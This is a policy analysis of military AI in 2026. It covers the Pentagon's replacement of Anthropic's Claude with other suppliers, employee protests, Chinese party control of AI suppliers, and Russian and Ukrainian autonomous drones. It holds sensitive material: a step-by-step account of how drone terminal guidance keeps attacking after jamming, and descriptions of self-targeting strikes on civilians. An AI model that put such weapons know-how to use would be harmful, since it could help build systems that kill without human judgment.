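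OpenAI claims more power to enforce its terms than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, but OpenAI runs its own classifiers, which are programs that check how people use the model. OpenAI also has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military, and it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards.

This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Just after signing with a supplier that claimed continuing control, the Pentagon told a court that it feared interference from Anthropic, which had no access to the deployed model. It had also accepted a restriction on surveillance of Americans one day before Hegseth signed the designation. The two companies still differed on the weapons limit, so the contracts don't prove that the Pentagon's stated reasons were false. But they suggest that it objected less to a supplier having technical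 control than to a supplier claiming the right to forbid a lawful use.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still has these powers. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. In July the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*).

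### The eight suppliers

The Pentagon announced its full list on 1 May 2026 in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The agreements cover networks for secret and top-secret data and allow "lawful operational use".

| Supplier | Date of agreement | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | February 2026 | All lawful use; no text published |
| OpenAI | 27 February, amended 2 March | All lawful purposes; no deliberate surveillance of Americans; cloud only; OpenAI runs the safeguards |
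| Google | Late April | Any lawful government purpose; non-binding wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons; Google adjusts filters on request |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | Announced 1 May | Reportedly similar to "any lawful purpose" |
| Oracle, Reflection | Announced 1 May | "Lawful operational use"; no text published |

The list of eight companies overstates how many replacements for Claude the Pentagon had. Emil Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and according to Warren, Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight were authorised to run on classified networks at the time (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026).

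Warren complains that the Pentagon has told Congress almost nothing about the contracts beyond the words "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of the eight contracts, any differences between them, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the suppliers terms that it refused Anthropic. Without those answers, Congress has to rely on press leaks and the parts that suppliers choose to publish.

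### What it cost the military to replace Claude

When Hegseth excluded Anthropic, Claude was the only advanced commercial model running on the military's classified networks. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters article republished by Military Times, describes the disruption in March. Palantir had built parts of Maven Smart System with Claude's coding tool and had to rebuild them. Developers lost software agents they had made to search large amounts of data, and one official said staff were doing some of Claude's work by hand in Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs a defence contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

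Some staff delayed because they expected the two sides to settle. The Pentagon's chief information officer had ruled that only she could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved off Anthropic, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use in late September, including in operations against Iran, and was embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). Both accounts might be partly true if Palantir had switched most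 of Maven's functions but some units still used older ones. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Whichever account is right, the replacement took just over seven months, about five weeks longer than Hegseth had allowed. It was still faster than Saunders expected, even though US forces were fighting a war for most of that time.

It is harder to judge how much capability the Pentagon lost by replacing Claude. In March, users told Reuters that Claude was the best model available and that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television that the change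 had not hampered operations. Michael and Sankar both had an interest in defending the change, and the users in March had just lost a tool they liked. All of them may have been right when they spoke, since the models improved a great deal in six months. Nobody appears to have published a test of the replacements on military tasks.

One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on the Pentagon's unclassified platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

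Other suppliers' models have therefore offset most of the effect of Anthropic's refusal on what the military can do. The Pentagon can use these models for any lawful purpose and no longer needs Claude. The refusal did delay full access to the replacements while the Pentagon rebuilt its systems, and it showed that a military can become very dependent on one company in under two years. But several suppliers are now on the same networks, so another company's refusal would probably cause a much shorter delay.

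Having several suppliers weakens their limits on use, but it may also make military AI safer and more reliable. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that users who can compare models' answers learn that these systems differ and make mistakes.

### Employee pressure in 2018 and 2026

Google's staff resisted again in 2026, with less success. The letter against classified work had about a thousand signatures by early May, a quarter as many as in 2018. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues hadn't heard of the deal because Google never clearly announced the negotiations.

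Several people left Google over its military work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June after spending two months trying to prevent the agreement. He later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. A Google director also left that month over the military contracts, Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In October the researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned because he thought current models were "not robust enough" for military use and that Google could hardly monitor what happened to them. Better models and more access might remove that objection. The engineer Sofia Liguori, who had joined to work on electricity grids and resigned later in October, objected to helping to kill people at all, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer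 Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

None of this changed Google's agreement. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that staff have less influence now because layoffs have made them afraid for their jobs and managers hope AI will replace some engineers. She said that after 2018 Google also shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that employees had used to organise. Google says it has dedicated channels for ethical concerns and forbids retaliation.

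The Maven contract was also for a small, separate project that Google could drop without affecting its other business, whereas the newer contract covers Gemini, the company's main AI model. Rivals had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic had just shown what might happen to a company that refused. A manager who sympathised with the protesters would have had stronger reasons to overrule them in 2026 than in 2018.

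Pressure worked better on OpenAI, whose February deal provoked staff dissent, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic", apologised and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The stronger surveillance clause is the only clear concession that internal or outside pressure won from a supplier in 2026, although it is impossible to tell how much employees and customers each contributed.

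Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was unusual for people working at its competitors. The brief defended Anthropic's right to refuse, but it could not make OpenAI or Google refuse as well.

Even the successful 2018 protest at Google did not stop Maven, because Palantir took over the work. Employees can sometimes change what their company does, but to restrain the military they would have to persuade every capable supplier to refuse the work, or Congress to pass a law.

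### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic gave up a major safety commitment in the same period. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

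Anthropic dropped the pledge on the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but the timing is poor evidence that the two were connected. Dropping the pledge, which concerned how Anthropic develops its models, gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for in the dispute over how the military may use them.

A company might have reason to keep its limits on military use while dropping a pledge to pause. A pause may do little good if rivals carry on, and it could hand the lead to a less careful developer. The leader in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues faces the same pressure. But refusing to take part in mass surveillance achieves at least one aim whatever rivals do, which is to keep the company itself out of it.

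The costs also differ, because a long pause would threaten Anthropic's whole business, while the military limits mainly threatened its defence work and the customers connected with it. Those limits were expensive, but a company can survive losing one market more easily than falling behind in all of them.

A promise is also easier to rewrite when its meaning was always a matter of judgement. Anthropic decided for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, whereas anyone can see whether a contract permits mass surveillance. Once Amodei had refused in public, giving way would have damaged his standing with staff and customers.

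A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic kept its limits on military use because it could bear the consequences, and dropped its pledge to pause because keeping it might have meant losing the race. The public evidence fits this about as well as it fits a principled distinction. The two decisions are also somewhat in tension. If pausing alone is pointless because rivals will continue, then refusing alone does little to protect Americans from surveillance, because the Pentagon can buy another model. Anthropic can answer that it is responsible for what its own model does, even when it cannot change the outcome. But a company is also responsible for building a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, so the same reasoning supported keeping the pledge to pause.

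## China: party direction of military AI and the brakes that remain

American AI companies can still turn down a Pentagon contract and sue if the government punishes them, but it is much less clear what a Chinese company can do. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Chinese Communist Party. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that Xi Jinping wants the PLA to finish most of its modernisation by 2035 and to be a "world-class" military by mid-century. The last stage, which Chinese planners call intelligentisation, is to build AI and other new technologies into the whole force.

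### How the party directs companies and universities

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the origins of military-civil fusion to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present version in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of his defence policy. Much of it is encouragement, such as reforms that let civilian companies compete for defence contracts, though commentators often describe it as a duty to hand technology to the army. Officials now use the term less in public, but their goals seem unchanged.

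The party also operates inside companies. Its constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with three or more party members, and company law obliges firms to let that organisation operate. In a state-owned company, the party organisation discusses major decisions before managers take them. In a private company, it has no formal power over contracts, but it can pass on the party's wishes to managers and report back on what they are doing.

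Shareholdings also give the state influence over companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with one of its three board seats. Other stakes are much larger. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016 by a former engineer at a state aircraft institute, received large investments from two provincial-level governments. The company sold the PLA a combat drone, one of the first complete military systems known to have come from outside the state-owned arms industry.

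People who argue that no Chinese company can refuse the state usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work. That law fits a demand for user data much better than an order to build a targeting system. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is more relevant to such an order, because it lets the government requisition civilian resources once the country mobilises for war. The United States has the Defense Production Act for similar purposes, but an American company could challenge an order under it before an independent judge.

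Kot describes China's economy as "state-permeated capitalism", in which officials steer private capital by informal as well as formal means. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view after he criticised financial regulators. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) reports that, more recently, the government stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated Meta's purchase of the firm, and then blocked the deal. Other founders can learn from such cases without receiving any order.

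### From a computer maker in Shanxi to PLA contracts

The PLA publishes notices of some of its purchases, and these are the best public evidence of who supplies it. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The notices named 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. Among the 338 organisations that won at least two, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions. Their contracts were smaller, though, averaging about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies.

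The notices that gave a price totaled only $535.5 million over two years, and they exclude classified purchases. But the requests were often for things close to combat. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, found that the PLA asked for software to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources.

Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company in a coal-mining region of northern China, is one of the better-documented suppliers. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes how it came to work for the PLA. The company builds computers mainly around Huawei processors and AI chips, and advertises that its core components are made in China. It joined a national scheme to replace foreign information technology, reportedly as the only wholly private firm, and sold equipment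 to state-owned finance companies. It also qualified for classified projects, which allowed it to compete with state-owned arms makers.

The company then won defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of renminbi. It also won one of the PLA's biggest contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models. In February 2026, however, the PLA banned the company from all military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified documents in a bid. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), QOSHE's repost of an article by the policy analyst Charles Sun, reports the ban, which also covered the company's legal representative and bidding agent.

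The company seems to have acted voluntarily when it sought military work, shaped its products to suit the buyer and apparently lied to win more of that work.

Universities also supply the PLA. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, won 15 of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues counted. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that lets sensors and weapons share targets. Chin reports in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that the military announced this contract six days after a study from the university set out the idea. That is too short for an ordinary tender, so the researchers and the PLA were probably already in contact. Another of the university's projects was to help the PLA track fast-moving targets with layers of AI models.

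### Whether a Chinese company can refuse

A company can refuse the PLA by not bidding, by turning down a direct request, or by selling its technology with conditions on its use. The evidence for each is different.

Companies can almost certainly decline to bid, since most never appear in the notices. Those that do bid have commercial reasons. According to McFaul and colleagues, winning a public contract can lead to unpublished ones, margins can be better than in the civilian market, and registered military suppliers receive subsidies. Some firms advertise their military work. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, describes an AI start-up called Jingan that boasted of intercepting audio linked to an American B-2 bomber. Experts thought the claim was almost certainly exaggerated, but the firm clearly wanted the army's business. DataExa, which sells software to China's central bank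 and to China Mobile, launched a military version of an AI agent in March 2026, according to the newsletter article *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*.

Other firms find military work unattractive. An employee of a leading Chinese technology company complained of the military's strict cost control and slow purchasing, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site. Private firms therefore struggle to fund long-term research for the PLA. Their reluctance to invest would matter much less if the PLA could order them to do the research.

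It is harder to say what happens when the PLA asks a particular company directly. The cases of Jack Ma and Manus suggest that an open refusal would be dangerous, although neither concerned military work. Between 2011 and 2014, the military stationed observers in a materials laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong that was developing parts for hypersonic aircraft. According to Kharon, the researchers reported their progress monthly, then weekly, and eventually daily. This shows how tightly the PLA can control a project, but not whether the laboratory could have turned it down.

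DeepSeek's licences are the closest thing to a test of conditions on use. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, had a licence that prohibited military use. A month later, DeepSeek released its next major model, R1, under a standard open licence without that restriction, and then did the same with an updated V3. By October 2025, Cheung and Lau had found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months in which the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek's models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one notice for a system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles.

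It is not known whether anyone pressed DeepSeek to drop the restriction. The company may have just wanted more people to use its models. *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* reports that DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions and that Reuters could not verify all the tenders. The PLA hardly needed DeepSeek's consent, because anyone can download the models and contractors such as 100 Trust can build on them. An American company that publishes its model in the same way also gives up control of it.

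Bargaining over civilian regulation is better documented. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* argues that Chinese technology companies increasingly help central and local authorities regulate AI, and take advantage of differences between regions. Companies may bargain in a similar way over prices and deadlines for military work, but no Chinese company is publicly known to have won a limit on how the PLA uses its product.

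Public records cannot establish whether companies supply the PLA willingly or because they are afraid to refuse, since the contract notices would look much the same either way. Informal requests leave no public record, and a firm that declined one would have good reason to keep quiet. Company ownership is also hard to trace. The voice-recognition company iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but its own executives were among the new owners. iFlytek Digital later won 20 PLA contracts, more than any other supplier without declared state ownership.

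The claim that no Chinese company can refuse military work is therefore too strong for ordinary tenders and unproven for direct requests. It is probably close to true of public refusals like Anthropic's. But even when a company can refuse, its refusal restrains the PLA very little, since thousands of others are bidding.

### What civilian AI regulation leaves out

China regulates civilian AI in detail, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Under these rules, companies must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content that the authorities consider a threat to national security or social stability. Wang argues that Beijing sees this ideological control as a core part of AI safety.

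China's 2023 generative AI rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so even without an explicit military exemption they do not cover a model that a contractor builds for a PLA headquarters. The Data Security Law of 2021 explicitly leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi commands the armed forces. The PLA does not appear to have published any counterpart to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot tell what approval such a weapon needs.

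The public cannot press for stricter rules either. Courts sometimes protect people from companies, and one recently ruled that an employer could not dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had taken over his job. But people who criticise the state risk being censored. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that data surveillance and a planned national online identity system would extend state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. A scholar who objected to a secret weapons programme is unlikely to be treated better.

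### What slows the PLA and what makes it more careful

Several things still hold back Chinese military AI. Some are safety constraints, because they make the PLA less likely to field or use a dangerous system, while others only delay such a system.

The party's insistence on control is probably the main reason people remain in charge of the PLA's weapons. PLA units have a political commissar who shares authority with the commander, and leaders who watch their officers this closely have reason to distrust software that nobody can explain. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep weapons under human control. Officers who must wait for permission to act also gain less from AI that advises them, and Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suggests that centralised decision-making may make it harder for the PLA to benefit from such AI.

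This is a safety constraint on machines that act without orders, but it does much less to protect people from an attack that Beijing has ordered. It might even favour automation in some cases, because leaders who doubt their officers' loyalty could prefer a weapon that follows its instructions exactly.

Chinese experts have also written frankly about the technology's faults. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of them, and most of the rest came from defence companies and universities. Many of these experts doubt that current systems are reliable enough for war, and they worry about opaque decisions, loss of control, civilian deaths and attacks on their own side. Some warn that unreliable AI weapons could start or escalate a war between great powers.

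Newer writing about DeepSeek is more enthusiastic but contains similar warnings. Cheung and Lau cite experts at a PLA academy who found that V3 sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. In their evaluations, defence research institutes criticised small test samples and results that were hard to reproduce under network stress. Favourable claims deserve the same scrutiny. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. That estimate allows the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, so the comparison is of very little use for judging the quality of the assessments.

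In the two-state game described earlier, these experts are saying that c, the harm an army suffers when its own untested systems fail, is high. If their superiors believe them, the PLA has a selfish reason to test. The warnings therefore support reliability rules much more than limits on use, and most of the experts still want China to build the systems. Their influence is uncertain. Bresnick does not claim that PLA leaders share their views, and censorship may have kept sharper criticism out of print.

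Weak data and a lack of combat experience mainly slow China's development of military AI. Some of the PLA's data exists only on paper, and its branches find it hard to share the rest. China last fought a major war in 1979, so its models learn largely from exercises and simulations that may not resemble a real battle. An army that understands this problem will wait or test more, but if it ignores the problem, the shortage of data makes the systems it fields more dangerous, because they are likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

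Corruption in the PLA and the campaign against it have mixed effects on safety. More than 100 senior officers have lost their posts, many over corruption in procurement, according to CSIS figures cited in Sun's QOSHE article. Punishing suppliers for false documents is a safety constraint, because an army that buys on false claims does not know what its systems can do. But Sun argues that the purges have depleted the offices that approve and oversee purchases, which favours private firms that deliver quickly. If he is right, the PLA may be buying faster with fewer people to check what it buys.

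American export controls on advanced chips only slow China's development of military AI. A chip shortage doesn't make weapons comply with the law or stop on command, and it may leave less computing power for testing them. Some restricted chips also get past the controls. PLA institutions still use restricted Nvidia A100 chips, according to a Reuters analysis reported in The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted chips, in an article listed by the Hoover Institution.

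The controls may even make it harder for Chinese companies to refuse military work. Sun argues that firms cut off from Nvidia have become more dependent on Huawei chips and on the government's favour, and that military contracts are a visible way to prove their loyalty. His evidence mostly concerns 100 Trust and similar companies, so it does more to show that this incentive is plausible than to measure its effect.

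### The five features of an unacceptable weapon

China has offered one limit on the use of military AI. In a working paper for UN talks in 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and classed a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all of five features.

Suppose the PLA launches a loitering drone, which carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds one model of tank. It attacks without human approval, but an operator can recall it. The table applies China's five features to this drone before and after enemy jamming cuts its radio link.

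| Feature | Meaning | Drone that can be recalled | Drone with its link cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries enough force to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Doubtful, since the operator can step in | Probably |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No | No |
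| Evolution | Learns by itself and exceeds what people expected of it | No | No |

Neither version of the drone counts as unacceptable. The recallable one lacks at least three of the features, and jamming adds only those that concern human control. Even a drone that nobody can stop falls outside the category as long as it looks for a particular kind of target and its software doesn't change. The Pentagon's directive would not ban this drone either, but it would require approval from senior officials.

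A weapon with all five features would kill indiscriminately, which the laws of war already forbid. It would also be nearly useless to a commander, who could neither stop it nor predict what it would learn to do. China therefore gives up almost nothing by renouncing it. A treaty on these terms would still allow nearly every autonomous weapon an army might want, though rivals are more likely to agree to a narrow list of extreme weapons than to a broad ban.

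China's description of acceptable weapons is stricter. Such weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The jammed drone doesn't meet these conditions either, so it belongs in neither category. If China treated every weapon outside the acceptable category as forbidden, it would have to give up drones that keep attacking after they lose contact. That would be a serious limit in a war with heavy jamming, and the paper does not commit China to it.

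### Whether a limit set by the party would last

One view is that China's limits on military AI are weak because the party can drop them without facing a court, a parliament or a hostile press. The other is that central control makes strict limits easier to impose. If Xi decided that no drone may attack without a person's approval, no supplier could sue and no legislature could delay the order. The government already moves quickly against civilian products it considers harmful, such as chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent.

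China could announce a limit as fast as the second view says, but enforcing one is harder. Corruption spread through military procurement even though the party claims absolute control over the PLA. 100 Trust held clearance for classified projects and said that Xi had reviewed its products three times, yet it submitted false documents. Officers and suppliers who can hide fraud from the party can also hide skipped tests or a disabled safeguard, and China has no independent journalists or legislators who might expose them.

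How long a limit lasts probably depends on whom it protects. The party will always want weapons under its leaders' control, so a rule against machines that act without their authority could survive intense competition. The party has no such interest in a rule that mainly protects foreign civilians, and nobody in China could stop the leadership from abandoning it. But if an enemy jammed its drones' links, a PLA that insisted on human control would lose the use of many of them, and its leaders could avoid that loss by letting the drones attack on their own.

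## Russia and Ukraine: the same war under different institutions

Russia and Ukraine jam the radio links to each other's drones, and both have responded by having onboard software carry out more of the attack. Nobody outside the PLA knows whether it would let its drones attack on their own if an enemy jammed their links.

Russia and Ukraine are fighting the same war with similar drones, but their institutions are very different. In Russia the defence ministry directs the effort and few people can object. Ukraine has private companies that compete for military orders, a parliament that must approve the defence minister, and journalists who question what the army does. If institutions determine how far a state goes towards autonomous weapons, Ukraine should have stopped well short of Russia, but if military pressure does, both should have gone about as far.

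### How terminal guidance works

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by live video over a radio link. Jamming overwhelms the link with noise, often just before the drone reaches its target. With terminal guidance, or "target lock", a computer on the drone steers the last stretch of the flight. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* outlines such an attack as explained by Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former pilot who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment.

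1. The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy and looks for a target on the video.
2. The pilot chooses one, such as a truck, and marks it for the guidance software.
3. The software tracks the truck through the drone's camera and steers towards it.
4. Jamming cuts the video and the control link.
5. The software keeps steering until the drone hits the truck.

Human judgment about the target ends at step 2. The pilot may still be able to call off the attack, but nobody can once the link fails. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, found that software could recognise targets from about 1 km away in combat. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in 36 seconds. In that time the soldiers in the truck might get out and surrender, or a civilian car might pull up beside it. This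 gap isn't new, since an artillery crew can't recall a shell either. The Pentagon's directive would class this drone as semi-autonomous because a person selected the particular truck.

It becomes an autonomous weapon once the software also does step 2. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one Ukrainian expert describes a drone that an operator guides to an area, where it finds a target by itself if the link is gone. The operator has chosen only a place and a kind of target. The camera and computer can be much the same, so an army may be able to make this change with little more than new software.

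Some attacks are hard to classify as either human-controlled or autonomous. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in trucks and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports Ukraine's statement that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected a target. People had planned the route, but software made the final check on the target.

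### What the hit rates measure

Terminal guidance was rare in 2024, when Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use began on short-range drones in 2025 and on mid-range ones in 2026. The defence ministry now wants terminal guidance on every drone at the front.

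CSIS's estimate of how well the technology works relies on officials and manufacturers, and Kirichenko (2025) gives a different estimate in an article for the US Army War College. *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Shpodareva, 2026) describes a test the ministry ran in September 2026. An unnamed defence source gave Janes (2026) performance figures for the Hornet, an attack drone with a range of more than 200 km.

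| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Hits rise from 10–20% to 70–80% of attacks | CSIS, from interviews |
| Hits rise from 30–50% to about 80% | Kirichenko |
| Six of seven makers hit a moving vehicle at least twice in three tries | Ukraine's defence ministry, which ran the test |
| AI-guided hits rose tenfold between January and September 2026 | Ukraine's defence ministry, with no starting number |
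| Ukraine used over 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance | One source who spoke to Janes |

The first two rows give similar hit rates with the software but different rates without it. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, a unit needs nearly seven drones for each hit on average. At 75 per cent it needs 1.3, so the software saves more than five drones per hit. If unaided pilots already hit 40 per cent of the time, they need only 2.5 drones, and raising the rate to 80 per cent saves just over one. Even the smaller saving is attractive to an army short of pilots, but the larger one would be almost impossible to give up.

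Nobody appears to have published strike records that would let outsiders settle this. Jamming makes terminal guidance useful, but it also blanks the pilot's screen before impact, so the pilot can't see the result. A manufacturer of targeting software acknowledged this problem to The Christian Science Monitor in November 2024. His company had sold more than 15,000 units, but he could cite only three tanks that its systems had definitely destroyed, along with "a lot" of strikes on supply targets.

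The ministry's test was also easier to pass than it sounds. Each drone flew two kilometres, locked on to a lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and attacked without the pilot touching the controls. Makers that scored two hits in three tries received a recommendation for purchase. A drone that hits half the time would have an even chance of passing. Shpodareva mentions no decoys or civilian vehicles, so the test seems to have measured whether a drone hits what it locks on to, not whether it would avoid attacking the wrong vehicle.

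Pilots disagree about the technology as well. One told Reuters that without it, his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). Another, whose unit tried AI targeting, called it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on rough ground, according to Euromaidan Press. They may have used different products, or the same kind of product a year apart.

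### Who directs military AI in Russia

The Russian defence ministry has run a classified robotics programme since 2014. In July 2022 it adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which became public at the United Nations in March 2023. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024) finds that early failures in Ukraine led the government to centralise AI development and force military and civilian organisations to cooperate more. The state conglomerate Rostec, which owns much of the arms industry, cannot refuse the ministry's requests.

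Volunteers have had a larger role in drones than this suggests. Babel's *Росія створила безпілотний центр «Рубікон» і продовжує його масштабувати* describes how projects such as Judgment Day developed new methods with volunteers' money, though their experience spread unevenly through the army. In August 2024 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, created the Rubicon centre to bring research, purchasing and combat use together. Its units get drones directly from manufacturers and report problems back to them.

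Volunteers are an unlikely source of constraint. They can stop giving, but they raised money because they wanted the army to have more drones. Rubicon has a deputy commander for legal affairs, although there is no public sign that this officer can stop a weapon.

Russian military writers expect machines to replace people in combat eventually, but CNAS found that for the near term they insist on keeping humans firmly in the loop. Official descriptions of current drones are vaguer. In June 2026 Defence Minister Belousov said that AI handled image recognition, automatic target capture and navigation, the state-owned outlet Sputnik Japan reported in *露ドローン、AI導入で画像認識、自動捕捉＝ベロウソフ国防相* (2026). That description could equally fit terminal guidance or an autonomous weapon.

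### Sanctions, emigration and a $249 computer

Shortages are the main limit on Russian military AI. Many IT specialists left the country after the invasion. For an engineer who objected to the war, leaving was one of the few safe ways to refuse, though people also left for other reasons. Sanctions cut Russia off from established suppliers, and the government has turned to domestic production and to China.

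Small drones need very little of the computing power Russia lacks. Ukrainian investigators have found the Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, in four families of Russian weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The cheapest version costs $249. Tom's Hardware reports that such modules fall outside the US export controls on data-centre AI chips. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* notes that the United States does restrict exports to Russia for military use, but Nvidia says it can't track its products once resellers have them.

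One of these computers, found in a new cruise missile, dates from March 2025, according to Ukrainian military intelligence data cited in Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile*. So it reached Russia at least three years after the invasion. The agency concludes that Russia still can't replace foreign parts and that allies should tighten sanctions. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the find also shows how easily the parts get through.

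Shortages can also make Russia less careful. CNAS warns that if Moscow sees itself falling behind, it may accept more risk in how it uses AI. Sanctions may make skipping tests look like the only way to catch up, though in the two-state game they don't raise c, the harm from a state's own untested systems.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials concluded that the drone's operators had chosen the petrol station and left the exact target to software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, The New York Times, 2026) quotes Bondar's judgement that the strike would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians.

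The evidence is good but one-sided. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen in the group sent radio signals. Investigators say they could read the unencrypted terrain images and the code listing the kinds of target. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two other drones contained its computers, but this does not show what the software did. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could also lack an antenna, so the case for autonomy depends heavily on the code, which only Ukrainian investigators appear to have examined.

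This was less clearly an autonomous weapon than the headlines suggest. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". A lawyer might argue that the tanks at one petrol station are a specific group of targets that the operator selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

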